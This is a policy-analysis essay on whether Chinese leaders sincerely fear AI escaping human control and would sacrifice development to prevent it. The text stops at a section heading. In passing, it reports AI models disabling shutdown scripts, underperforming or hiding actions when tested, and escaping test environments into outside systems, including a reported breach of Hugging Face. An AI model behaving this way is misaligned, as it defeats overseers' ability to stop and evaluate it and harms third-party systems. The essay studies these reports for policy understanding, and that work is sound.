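# Fear of Uncontrollable AI and Its Priority in Chinese Policy

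## Two claims about China and uncontrollable AI

Chinese officials warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may escape human control, yet the same government pushes its companies to catch up with the United States in building it. Both messages came from Beijing within two days in September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called on Saturday the 12th for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. On Sunday, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. On Monday, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei by complaining about "fearmongering". Rao (2026) combined the two messages in the headline *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

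What Chinese leaders fear and what they would give up are separate questions, and observers who treat them as one can go wrong in two ways. Someone who wants a deal with Beijing can read Sunday's essay as proof that China's leaders are frightened and will therefore bargain, while someone who distrusts Beijing can read Monday's answer as proof that the essay was insincere.

### Fear and sacrifice

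The fear claim is that China's leaders sincerely believe losing control of AI is a serious danger and are troubled by it. The sacrifice claim is that they would accept less economic, military or technological advantage to reduce that danger. "Leaders" means Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, and the other members of the Politburo, the Party's small ruling committee.

China's leaders could intensely fear losing control of AI and still not slow its development. Similarly, a smoker can dread lung cancer and keep smoking because he wants the cigarette more than the extra safety, or because he thinks he can stop later, before it matters. If he works in a room full of smokers, he also has the excuse that he will breathe smoke whether or not he quits. Governments that build AI alongside rivals have a strong form of that excuse. A system that escaped from a laboratory in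 California could do harm in Shanghai, so China's leaders could think that slowing down alone would do little to protect them.

The smoker's yearly scan is good evidence that he is afraid, but he can have it without giving up any cigarettes. Government spending on safety research, monitoring and emergency plans is similar. It supports the claim that a government fears uncontrollable AI, but it is little evidence that the government would make sacrifices to prevent it.

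Since either claim can hold without the other, there are four possible governments.

| Fear claim | Sacrifice claim | What the government would look like |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Worried leaders hold back a model that would have narrowed the gap with a rival. |
| True | False | Worried leaders fund safety research and emergency plans, and build at full speed. |
| False | True | Leaders lose no sleep over the danger but give up some advantage to lower it, as a calm householder pays for fire insurance. |
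| False | False | Leaders repeat warnings at conferences, where words are cheap, and spend nothing on the problem. |

When a government says it fears uncontrollable AI but gives up nothing to prevent it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the fear is real. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, faced this problem with the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that China signed in Britain in 2023. The declaration imposed no new duties on its signatories, and worry about being excluded from international rule-making gave Chinese officials another reason to sign. Sheehan left open whether Beijing had acted out of concern about the risks or for diplomatic reasons.

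The sacrifice claim also covers a wide range of sacrifices that leaders might accept, from delaying one product by a month to letting the United States pull years ahead. The claim may also hold only conditionally, because a government that refuses to slow down alone might agree to slow down together with its rivals.

### Loss of control, misuse and military accidents

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that AI systems act in ways that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop. The term covers events of widely varying severity. In a milder case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a sealed-off test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The most severe case is a scenario in the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding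 guidance first issued under China's internet regulator in 2024, in which future AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Chinese regulators also use the term for more ordinary problems. Their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

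Misuse differs from loss of control because the AI does what someone wants, and that person wants to do harm. A fraudster might fake a politician's voice, or a hacker might send an AI system to break into a power grid. A military accident can happen without anyone wanting harm. An automated command system might mistake a drill for an attack when officers have only seconds to decide, and a skirmish could turn into a war. A rough way to separate these cases is to ask whether the people in charge of the system could stop it if they wanted to. The hacker could but doesn't want to, and the officers could but notice the error too late. In a loss of control, the people in charge couldn't stop the system even if they wanted to. The categories can overlap, as when a criminal releases an agent that then spreads beyond the criminal's control.

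Party writers make these distinctions themselves. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). One paragraph of the essay lists deepfakes and automated attacks on water and power systems, then autonomous weapons and algorithmic misjudgement in war, and then, as an even more alarming risk, AI that escapes human constraints.

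Chen Yixin's September essay warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He named American models that might threaten China's critical infrastructure, and wrote that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up division. These are fears of misuse by foreigners. In the same month, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* contrasted American researchers' worry about out-of-control superintelligence with Chinese policymakers' attention to more immediate dangers, and attributed Beijing's new alarm to the hacking ability of the latest models. Chen's essay, the most-quoted Chinese warning of that weekend, therefore gives little support to the claim about fear of uncontrollable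 AI, even if it was sincere.

### *Anquan*, and the formula that contains it

Part of the confusion comes from language. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, protection against enemies. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the sense open. For years, senior leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged that they meant national security and China's own control over the technology, not the technical behaviour of the systems.

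In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a gathering of top Party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. This time the drafters placed the clause in a passage on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that they meant large-scale threats to the public, but he could not tell which ones. An official explainer cited jobs, privacy and international norms, while an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, cited the safety of large general-purpose models.

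*Anquan* has a third sense, the political security of the regime, which the English term "AI safety" lacks almost entirely. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards for AI services that the internet regulator released in 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 main risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability. Colville used the standards to argue against Sheehan and others who saw Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging. But the two sets of evidence are compatible, because Colville's concerns what a chatbot may tell the public and Sheehan's is a clause in a blueprint for handling emergencies. Chinese officials use *anquan* for both.

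The word also appears in the Party's standing formula on priorities, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Such formulas are called *tifa*, fixed phrases that leaders use to announce a settled position and that officials repeat word for word. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, notes that leaders use many *tifa* to join two goals that seem to conflict and to instruct officials to plan for them as a whole. Here the goals are growth and *anquan* in its broadest sense, from preventing industrial accidents to preserving Party rule.

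Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary on the journal's website about global AI governance, applies the formula to AI by asking for room in which industry can experiment, red lines that nobody may cross, and AI that always stays under human control. Xi makes a similar point by comparing AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency on that image, adds that a horse without reins may turn wild. None of this settles whether speed or steadiness should take priority when the two conflict. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing aims that have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017, with the balance shifting as Beijing's view of its own technological and economic strength has changed.

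### Who speaks for China

A minister, a newspaper and a professor may all describe the same danger, and their words do not carry the same weight. Wang ranks collectively approved documents highest because leaders have had to agree on them: the report to a Party Congress takes about a year and draws several thousand suggested revisions. Among newspaper articles Wang puts *People's Daily* editorials first and "commentator" articles after them, since both carry views that the Party's Central Committee has approved. An article that an official signs in person is only "semi-authoritative". With Xi, the ministries and the scholars added, a workable order of authority runs as follows, from the strongest evidence of what the leadership thinks to the weakest:

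1. Documents that the leadership approves collectively: Party Congress reports, plenum decisions, five-year plans.
2. Xi's speeches, and official summaries of what he told the Politburo.
3. *People's Daily* editorials, then its commentator articles, then essays in *Qiushi*.
4. Rules, plans and guidance from a single ministry or regulator.
5. Articles that officials sign in their own names, remarks by spokespeople, and ordinary commentary in state media.
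6. Papers and speeches by advisers and scholars.

Wang's history of the development-and-security formula shows why Xi's statements rank below the collective documents. Xi began pressing for equal weight on development and security in 2014, but the leadership as a whole adopted the phrase only in 2020. The public also seldom hears Xi directly on AI. The fullest public account of the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI was a Xinhua report, so the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* had to work from its carefully chosen wording.

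The *Qiushi* essay from November is the hardest to weigh. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It deserves more weight than Chen's essay but less than a plenum decision. Chen's essay appeared in a magazine run by the internet regulator, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*.

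The ministries have different jobs, which influence what they write. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, polices online content and now AI services. The Ministry of State Security handles counterintelligence, so one would expect its minister to see foreign influence behind AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, which draws up economic plans, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology focus mainly on economic growth. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and convenes experts on AI ethics. Sheehan found several parts of the state competing to lead AI governance, so a text from any of them may be an attempt to gain authority as well as a statement of belief.

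An institution can rank low in this order and still have legal authority. The Cyberspace Administration ranks far below the Politburo as a guide to what leaders believe, but Colville points out that no company may lawfully launch an AI model in China without first filing it with the agency.

Officials show loyalty by echoing a leader's phrases, a practice called *biaotai*, so fifty speeches containing the same sentence are little stronger evidence of the conviction behind it than one speech. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders hurried to align themselves with Xi's priorities after the 2025 study session.

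Advisers have the least authority, but their ideas can reach the leadership. According to Sheehan, Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their American peers, and they fill the government's advisory bodies. In 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry issued a set of ethical norms demanding that AI always remain under human control. Sheehan classed the norms as soft law from a single ministry that did not necessarily reflect the leadership's view. The same demand appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Xi repeated it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ChinaTalk also noticed that Xi's reported remarks on AI risk at the 2025 study session resembled papers that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes had handed out at a summit in Paris.

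More authoritative Chinese texts tend to describe AI risk in less detail, so those that commit the leadership most firmly also leave the most doubt about which danger its members had in mind. Guidance from a regulator mentions AI that copies itself and seeks power, Xi speaks of human control, and the Third Plenum's decision has one clause on AI *anquan*.

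## Whether the fear is sincere

Xi Jinping and the Politburo don't take outsiders' questions about what worries them, so anyone judging their sincerity has to rely on published texts and visible actions. Here, a fear counts as sincere if leaders believe the danger is real, would believe it even without a foreign audience, and let it shape their planning.

The most useful evidence is behaviour that one would expect from a government that believed in the danger and not from one that only talked about it. That suggests five tests:

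1. Domestic audience: do officials give the warning to the Chinese readers who would have to act on it?
2. Technical detail: do the authors describe particular ways in which control could fail?
3. Rising authority: has the warning climbed from expert committees towards Xi and the documents that leaders approve collectively?
4. Consistency over time: do officials keep repeating it, including when no summit is near?
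5. Follow-through: do standards, monitoring or emergency plans come after the words?

All five signs of sincerity can mislead. Officials know that foreigners read Party journals, and drafters can copy technical detail from foreign research. Once Xi has used a phrase, lower officials repeat it out of loyalty, which makes a warning look more consistent than it is. Follow-through is the hardest to fake because it takes staff and money.

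### Three versions of the Framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, devotes one sentence of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to the scenario of AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. In its English translation, the committee calls this a risk. The Chinese original seems more tentative, since Reuters, in The Straits Times, translated it as something that could not be ruled out.

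The 2024 text shows that somebody on the committee knew of the danger and thought it worth mentioning, but the drafters did not treat it as urgent. They put it last of 26 AI safety risks, in a group on ethics, after discrimination and changing views on work and fertility. Foreign export restrictions come thirteenth. The first countermeasure for the ethics group is to filter training data and check outputs, which might reduce discrimination but would do little to stop a system that was copying itself. Elsewhere the drafters use "loss of control" for ordinary breakdowns in areas such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

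A year later the committee covered loss of control at much greater length. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts to gather resources and seek power. Regulators can adjust their rules as they go if progress is steady, but a leap would leave them no time. Version 2.0 also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival.

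*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes practical proposals. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle of human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggest "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically, for "extreme situations". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of version 2.0, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of its most important updates because it brought existential dangers into policy.

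Counting how often the word 失控 ("loss of control") appears would exaggerate the change. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage of version 2.0 on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the worry is that terrorists might learn from a chatbot, which is misuse. Chinese specialists had also not settled what the word meant. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reported that Chinese literature had no definition of the term for AI, so it explained the term as the opposite of control.

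A circuit breaker is only useful if the system can't prevent people from using it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses this problem in a box on unexpected behaviour, based on industry reports. It describes models that were ordered to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment and into real external systems to get a better score. That last case closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TC260 published the framework about two months later.

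The drafters also moved such behaviour from a distant ethical matter in 2024 to the first group of risks in 2026, where "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期) appears alongside false answers and weak safeguards. They now list escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society as well. In a passage on hacking, they describe an agent that pursues a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack a computer system on its own, and carries out the attack. This is a clear case of loss of control because nobody involved wants any harm. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) of improving itself, and calls for "vigilance" (警惕) about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

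The Framework's technical detail improved greatly in two years. Much of it came from published reports, many of them probably foreign, but this is weak evidence against sincerity, because Chinese regulators who worried about losing control would naturally read the research of the laboratories that encountered the problem first. If they had wanted only to sound responsible, the single sentence from 2024 would have been enough.

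The evidence on follow-through is more mixed. The Framework has no legal force, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content, not dangers such as a model resisting being switched off. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to follow-through on loss of control. They say developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

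### The Framework's intended readers

If the committee wrote the Framework mainly for foreign readers, as a piece of diplomacy, its warnings are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials think. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0 and found some support for it. The drafters describe version 1.0 as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments. They published both versions in Chinese and English, and they call for countries to share information about AI threats.

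Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. Their best evidence is that the Framework has led to domestic standards. They also point out that the regulator released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN, China instead presented a vague initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. They argue that a text written for domestic readers is much more likely to reflect real Chinese thinking about the risks.

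The committee publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework at about the same time every year, so the timing of the 2026 release is weak evidence of a signal, even though it came shortly before talks between Washington and Beijing. China Daily (2024) reported on the first version alongside that year's Cybersecurity Week. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, dates the second to 15 September, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) puts the third at the opening ceremony on 14 September.

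Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, took the opposite view of version 3.0, calling it "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because it also came out in English. The translation shows that the committee wanted foreigners to read it. But the translation follows a complete Chinese text of nearly fifty pages, which includes separate instructions for the companies that develop, deploy and run AI systems that would be of little use to a foreign ministry.

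The Chinese public heard much less about the danger. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster, covers the grading of risks, the duties of companies and the exchange of threat information. An official from the regulator's technical centre discusses contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source software, but nobody in the piece mentions loss of control. The regulator may not have wanted to alarm viewers, or its staff may regard loss of control as one risk among many. Warnings to engineers and officials are better evidence of sincerity than warnings to television audiences, because engineers and officials have to act on them.

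A larger weakness is inferring the leaders' views from the drafters' views. Sheehan and Singer treat version 2.0 as evidence about China's "AI policy community". Regulators, professors and staff from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei worked on it, but none of them sits on the Politburo.

### Xi on human control

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, according to Xinhua. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Xinhua's account is short and official, but Xi was speaking to the Politburo, with no foreigners present to impress.

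Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes him as wanting to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he also asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). ChinaTalk judged that he had raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda.

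This is the most authoritative Chinese statement on loss of control, and it is consistent with earlier ones. Xi had already demanded human control in his 2023 initiative, and in Shanghai he listed the same three kinds of preparation as he had to the Politburo. He explicitly mentioned loss of control ten months after TC260 had made preventing it a principle. That sequence fits the idea that the warning moved up from specialists to the top leader.

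The speech does less well on the other tests. Xi gave it to an international audience, at a conference that also promoted China's plans for global AI governance. Managing risk was one of the speech's four themes, alongside open innovation, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. Xi did not describe how control might fail. He did say that AI has "derivative" risks. Two months later TC260 included escape from human control in this category, but also effects on social structure, culture and the environment. Thorbecke notes that Xi repeated the demand for human control to Donald Trump, but he was again addressing a foreigner.

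After July, Xi's words spread through official documents. TC260 opened the preface of version 3.0 with a sentence from his speech and put his line on human control, almost unchanged, into the principle on preventing loss of control. These passages show that his words reached the regulators, but they aren't independent evidence of concern. The account of the disabled shutdown scripts is better evidence, since loyalty to Xi did not require it.

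MIRI's memo lists similar warnings from other leaders and diplomats over several years. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a runaway wild horse and that people must be able to "press the stop button". At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "grey rhino", a large and visible threat that people ignore. The statements are consistent, but most were made to foreign audiences. MIRI also collected them to show China's willingness to coordinate, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging ones.

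### The *Qiushi* essay

The most alarming language is in the essay that *Qiushi* published for Party members in November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of "escaping human constraints" (脱离人类约束). It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

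Sheehan found these lines very unusual for such an authoritative outlet, but some Chinese readers read the key term more mildly. jacquesthibs reports that they understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", a surge in AI activity, rather than AI improving itself faster and faster until it leaves humans far behind. The rest of the essay supports the stronger meaning. In the paragraph just before, Qing Yuan describes AI as capable of autonomous iteration and writes that advanced agents show signs of "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化), and that traditional methods therefore can't predict the limits of their abilities.

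The essay may express only the journal's own view, and Xi may never have discussed it, so it is limited as evidence about him. But *Qiushi* is a Party journal, and its editors would probably not have printed a warning about human survival if they thought the leadership considered the idea foolish. When the journal's website reran the first part of the essay on 27 November, the editors kept the sentence on human survival. At the least, Party writers may now treat extinction by AI as a respectable concern.

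Qing Yuan doesn't call for slowing down. This is evidence about willingness to make sacrifices but little evidence of whether the fear is sincere, although some critics consider it telling. The proposed remedies are a better reason for doubt. Qing Yuan proposes research on tools that detect risks, a system of laws, monitoring and emergency response, and international cooperation that starts with "low-sensitivity" subjects (climate warnings, public health and disaster relief). The first two would help against loss of control. A joint flood-warning system would help only by building trust for harder talks, which is the reason Qing Yuan gives for starting with such subjects.

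The timing is also consistent with a diplomatic motive. The essay was published on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI. The second publication came eight days after the meeting, which is hard to explain if the essay was meant only to prepare for that summit. However, another summit, in Florida, was still to come.

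Chinese readers had seen the idea before. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In October The Paper published an interview titled *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), or "Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?" Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, attributed the figure to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. He told the Shanghai outlet that the race had to slow down and that this would require an understanding between China and the United States. The website of *China Youth Daily* also carried the interview. Editors take less risk in publishing a foreigner's opinion than a Chinese official's, but censors would have stopped the interview if they had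 wanted to keep such fears from the public.

### Diplomacy and the safety association

Wong and Fedasiuk make the sceptical case that Chinese talk of AI safety serves diplomacy. It certainly has diplomatic uses. A government that warns of shared dangers can ask to take part wherever others write the rules, and it can present American restrictions as an obstacle to everyone's safety. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* does both. It argues that no country can manage AI's risks alone, then praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China promoted, and criticises "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. TC260's latest Framework also lists foreign technology monopolies and export controls among supply-chain risks.

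Diplomatic benefit explains China's speeches at the UN, Davos and Shanghai well. It is a weaker explanation for guidance on how engineers should interrupt a misbehaving agent, since few foreign ministers will read that guidance. The benefit makes China's warnings weaker evidence of fear, because Beijing would have a reason to give them anyway. But it doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent, since a useful warning can also be sincere.

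The same problem arises with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes, established in February 2025. Its leaders include some of the Chinese scientists most worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, as well as a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. These are unusually exposed positions for Chinese scientists, and they are hard to explain without real concern.

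The government's reasons for supporting them may be different. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest concluded that official backing stems mainly from a wish to give China a role in global AI governance. After Britain and the United States had set up institutes, China needed representatives for international meetings. If so, CnAISDA's existence is stronger evidence of its founders' fears than of the leaders'. The association may still influence the leaders. ChinaTalk observed that Xi's reported remarks to the Politburo resembled CnAISDA's papers. That would be consistent with the government creating the association for foreign meetings and then beginning to listen to it, but the resemblance could also come from shared advisers.

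### Doubts about how powerful AI will become

If senior Chinese officials think that large AI models are overhyped, they can repeat warnings about superintelligence without fearing it, because they don't expect the disaster those warnings describe.

Some accounts suggest that Chinese leaders may not strongly fear uncontrollable AI. In interviews published in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan said that Americans fit every development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts in most fields. Xi, he said, sees AI as a tool for improving a huge number of industries, from manufacturing to scientific research. American safety researchers have long been drawn to the conclusion that AGI is near, Sheehan added, but "China's political leadership has not". Reuters, in an article carried by the broadcaster CNA, similarly judged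 that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

Some Chinese thinkers doubt the technology's powers more directly. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that enormous spending on AI has brought few gains in productivity outside the technology sector. Jiang also thinks that current models can handle only repetitive tasks with rules that people can write down. Industry leaders may feel that the danger is elsewhere. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, did not sound afraid in remarks that Thorbecke quotes from Reuters. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies discuss, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks".

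Opinion in the companies seems to be moving the other way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, described the Chinese AI community as less interested in AGI timelines and self-improving systems than in practical applications. By September 2026, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics was telling Thompson that Chinese firms took both ideas more seriously than most people believed. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, and jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence that leaves humans far behind, and that this affects how they see the risks.

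Beliefs about how fast AI will advance probably matter as much as beliefs about how powerful it will become. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. Officials who share the Chinese researchers' view can believe in the danger and stay fairly calm, because they expect to see it coming. TC260's reference to a "leap" and *Qiushi*'s to an explosion are notable partly because they depart from that view.

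An official who is sceptical about superintelligence, or who thinks AGI is decades away, can still worry about milder forms of loss of control, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment this year. Most of the technical detail in the 2026 Framework concerns agents of that kind.

### What the tests support

The evidence of sincere fear is strongest for the regulators and technical experts. Since 2024 they have warned Chinese developers in growing detail, and they have begun to turn the warnings into guidelines and standards. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought the danger was imaginary.

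Xi and the Politburo probably believe that loss of control is a real risk and want the state to prepare for it. Xi raised AI's risks with the Politburo in 2025, mentioned loss of control himself in 2026, and has asked for the same kinds of preparation each time. It is much less certain that the danger troubles them deeply. Their public statements about it are brief, and the vivid warnings come from a standards committee and a journal. Sheehan, who gives the Chinese warnings more credit than many analysts do, doesn't think the leadership expects the kind of AI that alarms American researchers. A plenum decision that mentioned loss of control, or a binding standard that required developers to prove they could shut their systems down, would be good evidence of a stronger fear.

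## Whose control is feared to be lost

Xi Jinping asks that AI stay under human control but does not say which humans should control it. A Chinese official who worries about losing control of AI could mean any of three dangers. The first is loss of control in the strict sense, where nobody anywhere can direct or stop the system. The second is that the Party loses its hold on information and society, perhaps because people use perfectly obedient AI to spread rumours or read what censors have removed. The third is that foreigners use AI against China, for example to break into its power grid or steal its secrets. Only worry about the first danger supports the claim that Chinese officials fear uncontrollable AI.

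The vocabulary of Chinese AI policy makes it hard to tell whose control is feared to be lost. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, noted that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A commentary on the website China-US Focus, for instance, treats the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as a reason for China to build "independent and controllable" technology. The author worries that foreigners could cut China off from advanced models and chips.

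Arcesati also found a softer meaning in an essay that the Party's theory journal published the day before Xi spoke, where human control seemed to include people keeping their own judgement and power. A ministry that let software make all its decisions could lose control in this sense even if the software never malfunctioned. She thought Xi himself probably meant AI systems going astray when he mentioned loss of control, but she saw no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend.

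### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin's September essay shows how far apart these fears can be. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, gives its title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》. The translator David Cowhig (2026) renders this as a call to build "a strong security barrier" for AI and promote its "sound and orderly development". Chen begins with a summary of Xi's thinking on AI. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is "the primary driving force" and security is "the baseline requirement". He then sets out six risks, in this order:

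1. Political security. More than 500 million people in China use AI products, and "hostile forces" can use deepfakes and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" (认知战).
2. Cyberattacks. AI has made it much easier and cheaper to find software flaws and link them into an attack, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies use AI to collect Chinese data, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products.
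4. Technological monopoly. Countries with a lead in AI use export blacklists, technical standards and closed software to hold others back in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and tampered data may amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. War. Whoever has the better algorithms for finding and hitting targets will hold the initiative, as Chen thinks the American and Israeli conflict with Iran has shown.

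Chen puts an adversary or a rival at the centre of every risk except social governance, where he writes about bias and accountability. These are problems of badly run systems rather than of systems that nobody can stop. He also warns that outsiders could take over the permissions that users give to AI agents such as "Lobster" (龙虾), an open-source tool that became hugely popular in China in early 2026. He does not use the example to warn that agents may act on their own.

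Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking. His concern about the technology is still reasonable. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could change cyber operations within months.

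None of the six risks is AI escaping human control. Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), also observes that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. His job as China's spy chief partly explains this. Five months before his AI essay, he published a general list of threats to China in *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises the list, which included foreign-backed subversion, "hegemonic coercion", espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Much of his AI essay applies the same list to AI.

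Other people wrote about the behaviour of AI systems in the same magazine. In an earlier issue, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, complained that companies build their models first and add guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). A day after Chen's essay, the magazine's publisher named loss of control as a core risk in its new Framework, as Martin reports. The omission is therefore weak evidence about the leadership as a whole, but better evidence about Chen. He included social bias and battlefield targeting, neither a typical concern of a spy chief, so he could have included rogue AI if he had thought it one of the gravest dangers.

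Chen's remedies follow from the risks he describes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on AI laws. Chen also wants more research into key technologies, including computing chips and software, and he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". He doesn't propose slower development, which would make little sense as a response to these risks because a China with weaker AI would be more exposed to foreign hackers, monopolies and armies.

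### Control against speed
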